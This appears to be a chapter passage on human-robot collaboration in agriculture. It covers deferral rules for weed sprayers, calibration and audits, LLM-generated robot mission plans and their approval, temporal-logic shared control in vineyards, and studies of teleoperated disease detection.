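The allocation methods above give a task, or one stage of it, to a person or a machine. When the task is to recognise fruit, weeds or disease, a designer can also divide it case by case. The AI decision layer handles the plants it can classify reliably and passes the others to a person. Engineers call this deferral. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, how often the person is right and how long they take to answer.

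### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

A weed sprayer either sprays a plant or leaves it, and the plant is either a weed or part of the crop. This gives four possible outcomes:

| | The plant is a weed | The plant is a crop plant |
|---|---|---|
| Sprayer sprays it | Hit | False alarm: herbicide damages the crop |
| Sprayer leaves it | Miss: the weed keeps growing | Correct rejection |

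For a picking robot the target is a ripe fruit, and for a disease scanner it is an infected plant.

The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of a weed sprayer. If 5 plants in every 100 are weeds, a sprayer that never sprays is right about 95 per cent of the plants but misses every weed. Engineers therefore measure the hit rate, which is the share of weeds that the machine sprays, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of crop plants that it sprays.

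Both rates depend on how well the machine separates targets from everything else (its sensitivity) and how much evidence it needs before it acts (its threshold). Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A detector with a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent has a d′ of about 2. Lowering its threshold might raise the hit rate to 93 per cent, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate to 30 per cent, leaving d′ at about 2. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so reducing both requires higher sensitivity, which a better camera or model can provide.

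### Four levels of collaboration

Adding a person is another way to raise sensitivity. Bechar and Edan (2003) tried this in *Human-robot collaboration for improved target recognition of agricultural robots* because harvesting robots of the time found too few fruits and raised too many false alarms. They used images of melons taken in the field. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* (Benos, Moysiadis and colleagues, 2023) describes the four levels of human-robot collaboration that this and later studies compared, and matches them to Sheridan's ten-level scale.

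| Level | What the robot does | What the person does | Sheridan's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Nothing | Finds and marks every target | 1 |
| Robot recommends | Highlights likely targets | Confirms the real ones and marks any the robot missed | 3–4 |
| Robot marks | Marks the targets itself | Cancels false marks and adds any missed targets | 5–7 |
| Robot alone | Marks the targets itself | Nothing | 10 |

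The two shared levels have opposite results when the person does not respond, as do levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan's scale. If the system only recommends a mark, a real melon can go unmarked, while if it makes the mark itself, a leaf can be counted as a melon. When false alarms are a greater concern than misses, as when a false alarm would spray the crop with a herbicide that kills it, the designer should prefer recommendations.

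According to Benos and colleagues, collaboration in Bechar and Edan's experiment performed 4 per cent better than the person alone and 14 per cent better than the robot alone. The person must therefore have performed about 10 per cent better than the robot, whose help added little to the person's accuracy. Bechar and Edan also found that collaboration reduced detection time. Earlier melon experiments had compared four strategies, and *Human-Machine Collaboration for Melons Detection* (2000) reports that including a human operator cut detection time by 20 per cent and the number of operations by 40 per cent. These robots are more than 20 years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Comparing levels of collaboration is still useful, because a designer can repeat the comparison with any detector.

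Berenstein and Edan applied the four levels to spraying in *Human-robot cooperative precision spraying*. They defined the levels for marking the areas to spray and proposed a function that estimates the profit in dollars. In a later experiment, described in *Human-robot collaborative site-specific sprayer*, a remote operator worked with a robotic sprayer to find the targets, and the system used 50 per cent less spray material. That figure is the saving from the whole system and does not isolate the person's contribution.

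Benos and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment with strawberries in which experienced and inexperienced participants both preferred a robot that produced more false positives. This preference makes sense when someone reviews the results, because cancelling a false mark is easier than searching the foliage for a fruit the robot missed. Allowing more false positives would be a bad setting for a sprayer whose decisions nobody reviews.

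### The value of each outcome and the cost of time

A more accurate arrangement can still be worse if it is slow. Bechar, Edan and Meyer (2006), in *Optimal collaboration in human-robot target recognition systems*, therefore compared the levels with an objective function, a formula that reduces performance to a single value. Theirs is a weighted sum of performance measures that includes operational and time costs. A simplified function of this kind is:

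V = N[π(h·v_H + (1 − h)·v_M) + (1 − π)(f·v_FA + (1 − f)·v_CR)] − c·t

N is the number of objects examined, π the share that are targets, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. The four v terms are the values of a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. The work takes t seconds, and each second costs c.

Suppose a robot examines 1,000 objects, half of them ripe fruit. A hit earns $0.10, a false alarm costs $0.05, and the other outcomes count as zero. The hourly cost covers the person's wage and the machine's time. All the inputs in this table are invented.

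| Level | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Time | Value at $30 an hour | Value at $180 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 90% | 4% | 1,000 s | $35.67 | −$6.00 |
| Robot marks, person corrects | 94% | 6% | 500 s | $41.33 | $20.50 |
| Robot alone | 75% | 20% | 100 s | $31.67 | $27.50 |

Collaboration gives the best result when time costs less than about $117 an hour. Above that, the robot does better alone, although it recognises fruit less well, because the person's corrections are worth less than the delay costs. *Performance analysis of a human–robot collaborative target recognition system* (2011), a later analysis of the published function, also found that human decision time strongly affects performance.

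Bechar, Meyer and Edan (2009), in *An Objective Function to Evaluate Performance of Human-Robot Collaboration*, used numerical analysis to find the best level of human-robot collaboration for a range of cases. The human-alone level was never the best in these cases. The robot-alone level was best when the robot's sensitivity was higher than the person's. Otherwise, the best level depended on the task, the environment, and the characteristics of the person and robot. Their 2007 conference paper, *An objective function to evaluate performance of human-robot systems*, had claimed that optimal collaboration would "always" improve on the best performance of a single human detector. The 2009 paper weakened this to "in general". These results are calculated, and they hold only as far as the assumed hit rates, costs and decision times match those in a real field.

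These quantities change during a day's work, so the best level of collaboration can change too. In *Switching Between Collaboration Levels in a Human–Robot Target Recognition System*, Tkach, Bechar and Edan (2011) developed algorithms that switch levels in real time when the environment, the person or the robot changes. The algorithms apply a form of the adaptive allocation described earlier to target recognition.

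### A rule for deferring single plants

The four levels apply one arrangement to every object. A deferral rule instead decides plant by plant, using the model's probability p that the plant is a weed. The sprayer has three choices, and each has an expected cost:

- Spray: (1 − p)F, where F is the cost of spraying a crop plant.
- Leave: pM, where M is the cost of missing a weed.
- Ask: a + e[pM + (1 − p)F], where a is the cost of asking and e is the share of cases in which the person answers wrongly.

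The sprayer should spray the plant, leave it or ask a person, whichever has the lowest expected cost. In this example, spraying a crop plant costs 1.00, missing a weed costs 0.25, asking costs 0.05, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time on weeds and crop plants alike. If p is the probability that the plant is a weed, the expected cost is 1 − p for spraying, 0.25p for leaving the plant, and 0.05 + 0.05(0.25p + 1 − p), or 0.10 − 0.0375p, for asking.

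Asking has a lower expected loss than leaving the plant when 0.10 − 0.0375p < 0.25p, which means p is above 0.10/0.2875, or about 0.35. It has a lower expected loss than spraying when 0.10 − 0.0375p < 1 − p, which means p is below 0.90/0.9625, or about 0.94. The sprayer should therefore leave plants with p below about 0.35, spray those with p above about 0.94 and ask about the rest.

| Probability of a weed | Cost of leaving | Cost of spraying | Cost of asking | Cheapest choice |
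|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.900 | 0.096 | Leave |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.081 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.070 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 0.243 | 0.030 | 0.064 | Spray |

For other costs, asking is worthwhile when p is between (a + eF)/[(1 − e)M + eF] and [(1 − e)F − a]/[(1 − e)F + eM].

The range is not centred on 0.5 because a wrongly sprayed crop plant costs four times as much as a missed weed. At p = 0.60 the plant is probably a weed, but spraying it would be the most expensive choice. If nobody is available to ask, the two thresholds become one, F/(F + M) = 0.80, where spraying and leaving the plant cost the same.

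The range narrows as the person's time becomes more expensive. If asking costs 0.10, the sprayer should ask only between 0.52 and 0.88, and at 0.18 or more it should never ask. The range also narrows as the person makes more errors. At the original cost, it is about 0.63 to 0.88 with an error rate of 20 per cent, and it disappears at 37.5 per cent.

The formula must use the person's error rate on the plants that the sprayer would refer to them, which may be much higher than their average. A half-hidden seedling with two leaves can be as hard for an agronomist to identify as for a model. Someone who identifies 95 per cent of all plants correctly may do far worse on the doubtful ones, and a designer who uses the average will have the sprayer refer too many plants to that person.

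### Why calibration matters

The rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. For example, about 90 per cent of the plants to which it gives a 0.90 probability of being weeds should be weeds. The scores in the earlier calf example were not guaranteed to be calibrated.

A model can lose calibration even if the plants look the same. Suppose engineers calibrated it on fields where half the plants were weeds, and a farmer uses it in a field where one plant in ten is a weed. In the original fields, the odds that a plant scored at 0.97 was a weed were 0.97/0.03, or about 32.3 to 1. The new field has one weed for every nine crop plants, so the odds fall to 32.3/9, or about 3.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.78.

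The sprayer still scores these plants at 0.97, above the threshold of 0.94, so it sprays them without asking the person to check, just as the person was not asked about the undetected dog earlier. Among 1,000 plants with that score, the designer expects the sprayer to damage 30 crop plants, but it damages about 218. At a cost of 1.00 per crop plant, the loss is about 218, while asking the person about all 1,000 would have cost about 71.

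If only the proportion of weeds changes, the farmer can correct for it by counting plants in a few sample squares before the job. In the sparse field, the sprayer would need a score of about 0.992 to spray without a person's approval, and a person should check plants that score between 0.83 and that threshold. Dust on the lens, a new weed species or a different growth stage can distort the scores in ways that no simple formula corrects. The farmer then has to compare the scores with plants that somebody has identified by eye.

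### More plants than a person can check

A field sprayer moves too fast for a person to check the AI's judgment of individual plants. For example, a sprayer with a 24-metre boom travelling at 12 km/h, or 3.33 metres per second, covers 80 square metres a second. At ten plants to the square metre, the AI has to judge 800 plants a second. If it referred only 1 per cent of them to a person, that person would get eight questions a second. Someone who needs two seconds for each answer could keep up only if the sprayer slowed to a sixteenth of its speed, or 0.75 km/h. At full speed, each answer would also arrive too late, because a camera aimed one metre ahead of the nozzle leaves only 0.3 seconds to decide.

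The person therefore has to make the judgment before the job, by setting the threshold. Few farmers could say whether 0.80 or 0.95 is right, but they can say how many surviving weeds they would accept to save one crop plant. An answer of four gives F/(F + M) = 4/5, or 0.80. A grower of a valuable vegetable crop might answer 19, which gives 0.95. The farmer could enter this number on the display, and the machine could calculate the threshold from it.

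The sprayer could also leave the doubtful plants, record their positions and return after the person has looked at the pictures. The cost of asking then includes part of a second trip across the field. If the trip raises that cost to 0.18 or more per plant, asking no longer saves anything under the costs assumed above.

After the job, the person can check a random sample of the AI's decisions. The sample should include both sprayed and unsprayed plants, with high, low and middling scores, because reviewing only the doubtful plants would miss mistakes made with high confidence. If 300 randomly chosen decisions contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent (the upper 95 per cent limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of decisions checked). Checking 300 pictures at two seconds each takes ten minutes.

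An auditor who errs 5 per cent of the time would wrongly report about 15 errors among 300 correct decisions, so each apparent error needs a second look, preferably by another person or at the plant itself. An audit can reveal poor calibration with even fewer pictures. In the sparse field described above, 100 sprayed plants with a score of 0.97 would include about 22 crop plants instead of the expected 3. The farmer could then raise the threshold before the next field, although the audit would come too late to protect the plants already sprayed.

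### Asking for help in a greenhouse

A robot that inspects plants one at a time has more opportunities to refer a decision to a person. *Human-In-The-Loop* (Sreeram and Nof, 2021) simulated a robotic cart that scans greenhouse plants for early signs of disease, with human experts available part of the time. The simulation used the logic of HUB-CI, a collaboration platform that distributes information and decisions among people, robots and software. The system chose which plants to scan from their estimated risk of infection, and when it found a diseased plant, it added the neighbouring plants to the scanning list.

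The simulation compared two ways of including the expert. In sequential integration, the expert makes every judgment when available, and the robot makes the rest. Shared integration uses a simple deferral rule in which the robot refers a judgment to an expert only when its own scan is inconclusive and an expert is free. Each run lasted 100 time steps, and the researchers varied how many of those steps had an expert available.

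Sequential integration worked best with the expert available about 45 per cent of the time. Above that, fatigue made the simulated expert slower and less accurate, and costs rose steeply. Shared integration had no optimum, because an expert who was available did not have to work continuously. Its costs stayed fairly stable, averaging 738 units compared with 898 at the sequential optimum. But at best it missed 40 per cent of infected plants, compared with 32 per cent for sequential integration. Sreeram and Nof explain that shared control completes fewer tasks because the robot and the expert both spend time on a contentious plant.

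The choice of plants affected the number of completed tasks more than the expert's availability did. With the expert's availability at 45 per cent, HUB-CI completed 15.4 tasks per run, compared with 10.5 when the cart visited random plants without searching their neighbours. Raising availability from zero to 45 per cent increased HUB-CI's total only from 14.1 to 15.4.

No real expert took part in Sreeram and Nof's simulation. They assumed that people would do the tasks better than the robot at a higher cost, and they chose the point at which fatigue would set in. The 45 per cent optimum follows from those assumptions, so a greenhouse manager should not use it to plan shifts. Benos and colleagues also list three simulations of greenhouse stress in which collaboration saved time or improved efficiency. Sreeram's *Human-In-The-loop of Cyber Physical Agricultural Robotic Systems* describes interface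 software intended for testing the system in the real world.

### Does a person improve on the AI alone?

Experiments outside farming have tested real people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons on tasks such as classifying images and detecting fake reviews. The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, the standardised difference explained earlier.

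| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

A person and an AI together usually did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone. A manufacturer that compares farmers using AI only with farmers working without it can therefore report a real improvement even when the AI alone would have done better. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the comparison with the human alone, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high.

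Two tasks studied with the same research design illustrate why a person's skill relative to the AI's matters. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People checking the hotel reviews sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

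This agrees with the calculation by Bechar and colleagues that the robot should work alone when it is the more sensitive detector. It does not rule out deferral, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the sub-tasks between the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they do not settle whether dividing the work helps. A person who is worse than the AI overall can still help if they are better on a particular group of plants and see only those.

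Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person who prevents rare but very costly errors may be worth including even when the AI is more accurate on average. With the costs assumed for the sprayer, a person who prevented one false alarm and caused three misses would lower accuracy but still save 0.25.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, replied that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. A typical participant did 30 trials in one session, without practice or feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. In their re-analysis, the effect relative to the better partner alone was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference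 was larger where the AI explained its output (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations alone may do harm, and a display that highlights the leaf shape behind a classification should also let the farmer find out later whether the classification was correct. They warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning, and on a farm it may take weeks to find out whether the AI was right. The audit can provide the kind of feedback that most of the experiments left out, and do it sooner, by having a reviewer judge a picture, see the AI's answer and then learn what an agronomist found at that spot.

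Newer evidence still shows that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022–23. But two years after their meta-analysis, the same group published *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates as new studies appear. Combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone, so most of the research still cannot show whether the person was needed.

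### Approving a plan written by a language model

A person who cannot check individual plants may still be able to check the plan for the whole job. *Leveraging LLMs for Mission Planning in Precision Agriculture* (2025) describes a system that uses a large language model, an AI model that generates text, to turn a farmer's written request into a structured plan for a robot. The next step is called "approval", but no person takes part. Software checks the plan against a schema, a formal description of what a valid plan file may contain, and the robot repeats the check when the plan arrives.

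A schema check can catch a missing field or an impossible command, but not a misunderstanding. If the farmer asks for pictures of the young trees in the north block and the model writes a valid plan for the south block, the plan still passes the check.

A person may also be unable to correct the plan after the mission starts. *One For All* (2025), which extends the approach to robots with arms as well as wheels, explains that the robots must carry out missions without periodically reconnecting to cloud services to refine the plan or get more information. The best time for a person to approve the plan is therefore before the robot leaves.

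*As You Wish* (2026) adds formal verification, a mathematical check that a plan satisfies stated conditions. One language model writes the plan while another translates the request into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "the robot never sprays a row before photographing it". Software then tests the plan against those statements. This can catch errors that a schema check would miss, and the paper claims that non-specialists can use it to be sure the robot will satisfy their requests. That claim is too strong if both models can misread an ambiguous request in the same way, because the plan would then satisfy the wrong conditions.

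In *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025), an operator of vineyard robots describes an activity in ordinary language, and a planner builds a sequence from actions with defined preconditions and effects. While the robots work, the operator can ask about the current state and the next steps, and a language model answers using the plan. This helps the operator follow the work, but asking questions is not the same as approving the plan.

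The deferral calculation favours human approval much more strongly for plans than for single plants. Suppose that reading a plan takes five minutes at $30 an hour, or $2.50, and that a wrong plan would waste $2,000 of product. If the reader catches every wrong plan, the check pays for itself when more than one plan in 800 is wrong, or more than one in 400 if the reader catches only half.

To catch a misunderstanding, the farmer needs to see what the robot will do. A summary written by the same language model could repeat the farmer's words even if the plan contains the wrong block. A map drawn directly from the plan's coordinates, with the product and rate beside each row, gives the farmer something independent to compare with the request.

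## Sharing control of a robot's movements

A farmer who has approved a robot's plan may still need to change the robot's movements while it works, for instance to steer it round a fallen post or bring its arm closer to a bunch of grapes. The designer must decide how much of each movement the operator specifies and how much the robot's software calculates. Engineers mainly use four forms of control: direct teleoperation, waypoint commands, robot action with human help, and blended commands.

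### Four forms of control

In direct teleoperation, the operator commands every movement from a distance with a joystick, keyboard or hand controllers. With a robot arm, the operator continuously sets a target position and angle, and the arm tracks it, according to *Sampling-Based Grasp and Collision Prediction for Assisted Teleoperation* (2025). An arm has many joints, and moving them one at a time is slow, so software converts each hand movement into commands for all of them. The operator still cannot feel what the arm touches and may misjudge distances in the camera image.

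With waypoint commands, the operator chooses the route by marking points on a map or picture, and the machine control layer drives the robot from one point to the next.

When a robot acts with human help, it does most of the job itself and a person deals with the hard cases. In *Human-robot collaborative site-specific sprayer*, for example, a remote operator helped to find the targets. The operator can also begin the task and let the robot finish it. In *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), the operator selects an object, raises two fingers to enter autonomous mode and closes a fist to start the robot's final approach and grasp. The operator can take back control at any time, for example to turn a valve that the robot has grasped.

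Blended commands are a form of shared control, in which a person's commands and the machine's commands both shape the same movement. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) calls the person the pilot and the software the copilot. Some copilots combine the pilot's command with one from an existing planner, and they often have to infer what the pilot is trying to reach. If a copilot inferred the wrong target when picking grapes, it would pull the arm away from the right bunch. Other copilots learn to assist from the pilot's commands and the state of the robot, so they don't need a planner that can already do the task.

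### When robot assistance slows the operator

Robot assistance doesn't always save time. *Human-robot collaboration for agricultural Robot guidance* (2000), from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, compared four strategies for guiding a robot off-road. The operator gave either directions or waypoints, with or without the robot's assistance.

Assistance significantly reduced the task time and the number of commands when operators set waypoints, but when they gave directions, it made the task longer and each command took more time. One possible reason is that a direction soon goes out of date, so the operator has to consider a new suggestion every few metres, while a good waypoint replaces several commands. Because the robots and interfaces date from 2000, the experiment is better evidence that designers should test assistance separately for each form of control than that assistance will always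 help with waypoints.

### Writing a vineyard task in temporal logic

Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and their partners combined blended control with a formal description of the robot's task. *Enhancing Precision Agriculture Through Human-in-the-Loop Planning and Control* (Deka, Phodapol and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which comes from CANOPIES, a European project in which workers and robots harvest and prune table grapes together.

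The system uses linear temporal logic, the notation for the order of events that appeared in the previous section. A few symbols are enough for simple tasks:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □p | p is always true |
| ♢p | p is true now or at some later time |
| □♢p | p keeps becoming true, however long the robot runs |
| ¬p | p is false |
| p ∧ q | p and q are both true |

One robot's task in the vineyard was (□♢ loaded grapes) ∧ (□♢ unloaded), which means it had to keep loading and unloading grapes. With ♢ instead of □♢, it could load and unload once and then stop. Adding □¬r42 would forbid it from ever entering the part of the vineyard labelled r42.

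The designer divides the requirements into hard ones, which the robot must always meet, and soft ones, which it may break for a penalty. Avoiding obstacles would be a hard requirement, while keeping off a damp row might be a soft one. A number, β, sets the size of the penalty. The robot takes a long detour around the damp row if β is high and drives through it if β is low.

### From the formula to a plan

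The software turns the formula into a plan in five steps:

1. The robots explore the vineyard and build a map. The software divides it into a grid of 10 by 10 cells and removes those that contain posts.
2. It lists the moves and actions that are possible in each cell. In the test vineyard, a robot could pick up an empty box only in r45, get grapes only in r43 and deliver a full box only in r1.
3. It translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a graph that tracks progress on the task. Some of its states are "accepting", and the robot satisfies the formula if its run keeps returning to them forever.
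4. It combines the graph with the list of moves. Each state in the result describes where the robot is, what it is carrying and what the formula still requires.
5. It searches for the cheapest route through these states, using a method based on Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths. The resulting plan has a prefix, which the robot carries out once, and a suffix, which it repeats.

The loading robot started empty in r23. During its prefix, it went to r45 for a box, r43 for grapes and r1 for the delivery. It then repeated the round trip during its suffix.

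The list of actions, not the formula, determines where the robot delivers the grapes, because it allows deliveries only in r1. If somebody marked the wrong cell, the robot would take every box there and still satisfy its formula. Whoever approves the plan therefore needs to check the marked cells as well as the formula.

People can change the task in real time by choosing from a set of prewritten formulas. The robot also replans when it leaves the planned route. In the field test, a robot in r41 should have moved to r31, but a person walked towards it and its collision avoidance took it to r42 instead. The planner then worked out a new sequence from r42, and the robot returned to its task once the person had moved away.

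An earlier system from KTH also changed its plans according to how people steered. Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, simulated an office robot with a soft requirement to avoid one corridor. After an operator drove it through that corridor, the software lowered β from 30 to 16.35 and changed the plan to allow more such shortcuts. This saves the operator from entering preferences by hand, but on a farm the software could mistake a one-off detour for a preference. An operator who crossed a damp row once to get round a parked trailer might not want the robot to cross it every day.

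### The control law

When a person takes the joystick, Deka and colleagues' system combines the two commands as follows:

u = u_r(x) + k(x)·u_h(t)

- x is the robot's current state, which includes its position.
- u_r(x) is the command from the robot's own planner in that state.
- u_h(t) is the person's command at time t.
- k(x) is a weight between 0 and 1.
- u is the command that the robot carries out.

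The weight k on the person's command depends on how close the robot is to a trap state, from which it can no longer satisfy the hard requirements. Forbidden cells and collisions are trap states. As the robot approaches one, k falls towards 0 and the command loses its effect. Farther away, k is close to 1 and the command applies almost in full.

Guo and colleagues give an explicit formula for the weight:

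k = ρ(d − d_s) / [ρ(d − d_s) + ρ(ε + d_s − d)]

Here d is the distance to the nearest trap region, d_s is a safety distance and ε is the width of a buffer beyond that distance. The function ρ(s) equals e^(−1/s) when s is positive and 0 otherwise, which makes the weight change smoothly.

Suppose the safety distance is 0.5 metres and the buffer is 1 metre wide. The operator pushes the robot towards a forbidden cell at 0.6 metres per second, while the planner commands 0.2 metres per second away from it. (These values are invented.)

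| Distance to the cell | Weight k | Resulting speed towards the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 m or more | 1.00 | 0.40 m/s |
| 1.25 m | 0.94 | 0.36 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.50 | 0.10 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.06 | −0.16 m/s |
| 0.50 m or less | 0.00 | −0.20 m/s |

The robot slows as it approaches the cell and stops about 0.92 metres away, where the two commands cancel out. If the operator pushed the joystick harder, the robot would get closer, but at 0.5 metres the joystick would have no effect.

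Guo and colleagues prove that no human command can push the robot into a trap region, provided that the planner's command points away from the region at its boundary. The human's command has zero weight at the boundary, so the robot follows only the planner's command there. The proof also assumes that the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity, which a heavy machine sliding on a wet slope does not do.

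The guarantee also depends on knowing where the robot is. Deka and colleagues report that localisation errors sometimes placed their robot outside the planner's cells. In the example above, if the software placed the robot 1 metre further from the forbidden cell than it really was, the operator's command would still have half its weight at the boundary. The safety distance must therefore be larger than the likely position error.

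The law adds the two commands, so the operator never fully replaces the planner. To hold the robot still, the operator has to command the opposite of u_r. When they let go of the joystick, the robot goes back to its plan. The weight k also reduces every human command near a trap region, including helpful ones. If the robot were beside a forbidden cell and the operator saw a child whom the sensors had missed, the law would suppress the operator's attempt to steer away. The robot therefore needs a separate stop command that k does not affect.

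### What KTH tested in the field

Deka and colleagues tested the planning with two robots in a real vineyard at Aprilia, Italy. Both robots followed their plans. One replanned around a person, and the other stopped at the loading station, waited for a person to help load a box and then continued.

The control law was tested only in simulation. In two instances, a person gave the simulated robot steering commands, and it moved as directed without entering a trap state. The simulator used the same planner and navigation software as the field robots, but it could not reproduce every way a real robot slips or loses its position.

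Other tests of the approach were set indoors. In Guo and colleagues' simulated office, an operator drove the robot towards a forbidden room for 100 seconds, but the robot kept to its plan and stayed out of the room. *Reactive and human-in-the-loop planning and control of multi-robot systems under LTL specifications* (2023) describes a later laboratory experiment with three robots. A person walked among the robots while steering one with a joystick, and tried to guide it towards themselves.

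The KTH tests show that the functions can work, but they do not compare blended control with an ordinary joystick, so they do not show whether it makes vineyard work faster or safer. The tests relied on simulation, as is common in this field. Benos and colleagues found that simulation was the main method in the 32 studies they reviewed.

### Field workers and teleoperated robots in a simulated vineyard

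*Comparative Evaluation of VR-Enabled Robots and Human Operators for Targeted Disease Management* (Seyyedhasani, Udekwe and Qadri, 2025) simulates finding and treating diseased vines. A worker on foot or a teleoperated robot first covers 15 kilometres of rows to find the diseased spots, then returns to treat them. The robot's operator uses either a virtual-reality headset (the "immersive" version) or an ordinary screen.

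The current version of the study assumes that the worker walks at 1.4 metres per second and the robot drives at 0.9. A target counts as difficult if leaves partly hide it and the arm has to make complex movements to reach it. The robot arm needs 24 seconds for an easy target and 50 for a difficult one, based on laboratory measurements of a real arm. The results below are averages from 400 simulated trials with 30 targets.

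| | Detection | Treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker on foot | 3 h 00 min | 46 min | 3 h 46 min |
| Robot, ordinary screen | 4 h 39 min | 1 h 18 min | 5 h 57 min |
| Robot, headset | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 20 min | 6 h 09 min |

The robot with the headset took 63 per cent longer than the worker. Seyyedhasani and colleagues report the gap as 48 per cent because they divide the difference by the average of the two times rather than by the worker's time.

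The robot takes 63 per cent longer than the worker to complete the search, mostly because it travels more slowly. At 0.9 metres per second, it needs 4 hours 38 minutes to cover 15 kilometres, which is almost all of its detection time. When the researchers raised its speed to the worker's 1.4 metres per second, it took only about 11 per cent longer than the worker. If fatigue steadily slowed the worker to 1.1 metres per second during the search, the robot would take 44 per cent longer.

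Routing made little difference, because the current version gives the worker and the robot the same map of diseased spots and the same optimal route between them. In the first version, the worker had no record of the spots and had to walk the whole vineyard again, so the robot finished the treatment round up to 65 per cent faster. Seyyedhasani and colleagues now advise caution about such claims, because a worker can mark the spots with a handheld GPS unit or flagging tape. A manufacturer's comparison between a robot with a map and a worker without one would have the same flaw.

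The model leaves out rough ground, weather, obstacles, lost connections, the robot's operating cost and whether the treatment worked. At the study's wage of $15.81 an hour, the worker's labour costs about $60. An operator paid the same wage to control the robot throughout would cost about $97, plus the cost of the robot. Direct teleoperation therefore needs a justification other than speed, such as keeping people away from pesticides and extreme heat.

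### What a remote operator can see

A field experiment suggests that camera views matter more than the type of screen. In *HRI usability evaluation of interaction modes for a teleoperated agricultural robotic sprayer* (Adamides, Katsanos and colleagues, 2017), 30 people drove a robot along a vineyard and sprayed grape clusters. Each person tried all eight combinations of a computer screen or headset, one camera view or several, and a keyboard or gamepad. The number and placement of the views had the greatest effect on usability. The choice between screen and headset significantly affected only the workload participants felt.

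Better views help only if a camera can reach the right position. Udekwe and Seyyedhasani (2026), in *Remote Human-Robot Interaction in Greenhouses via Virtual Reality*, studied this problem with real plants. One operator wore a headset and controlled a wheeled robot that had an arm and a camera on its gripper. They inspected 14 pots for diseased leaves and judged whether the soil needed water, then repeated both tasks. An expert who examined the plants in person supplied the correct answers.

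The operator found 10 of the 20 diseased spots in the first trial and 12 in the second. Udekwe and Seyyedhasani report a success rate of 88 per cent, which counts a diseased plant as a success if the operator found any of its spots. For a robot that has to treat every spot, the relevant figure is the share of spots found, which was 60 per cent in the second trial.

In the soil task, the results depended on the leaves:

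| Type of plant | Correct in first trial | Correct in second trial | Average time per pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, single leaves | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3.23 s, then 3.23 s |
| Dense, overlapping leaves | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4.08 s, then 3.85 s |

Dense leaves hid the soil from the camera. With practice, the operator inspected these plants slightly faster but hardly more accurately, so Udekwe and Seyyedhasani conclude that more training or effort would not solve the problem. They suggest a camera that can look from several angles or a moisture probe on the gripper.

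The experiment was small, and the researchers sorted the plants into two groups after seeing the results. The grouping of two pots is doubtful. One held a mixture of plants but was counted as broad-leaved, and the other held a "little warty", which is not among the species they describe as dense. Without those pots, the second trial's scores would be 7 of 7 and 1 of 5, so the pattern does not depend on them. The pattern holds less well for disease, because the operator missed both spots on one broad-leaved plant but found some on dense ones.

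Hidden targets are hard for a robot, which is a reason to refer them to a person, but a remote person looks through the same camera and may see no more. A worker beside the vine can lift the leaves. In the deferral calculation from the previous section, the remote person would therefore have a high error rate on exactly the cases that the robot refers.

### What each form of control needs

None of these experiments compared all four forms of control, so the requirements below are engineering judgments based on the separate results and on how each form works.

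| Form of control | Tolerable delay | What the operator must see | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | A fraction of a second near plants or people | A continuous view of the path and the tool, from more than one angle | The whole task |
| Waypoint commands | Several seconds, if the robot stops for obstacles by itself | A map or picture clear enough to place the next point | A few seconds for each point |
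| Robot action with human help | Seconds or minutes, if the robot can wait safely | A close view of the doubtful target, from an angle that shows it | Depends on the number of hard cases |
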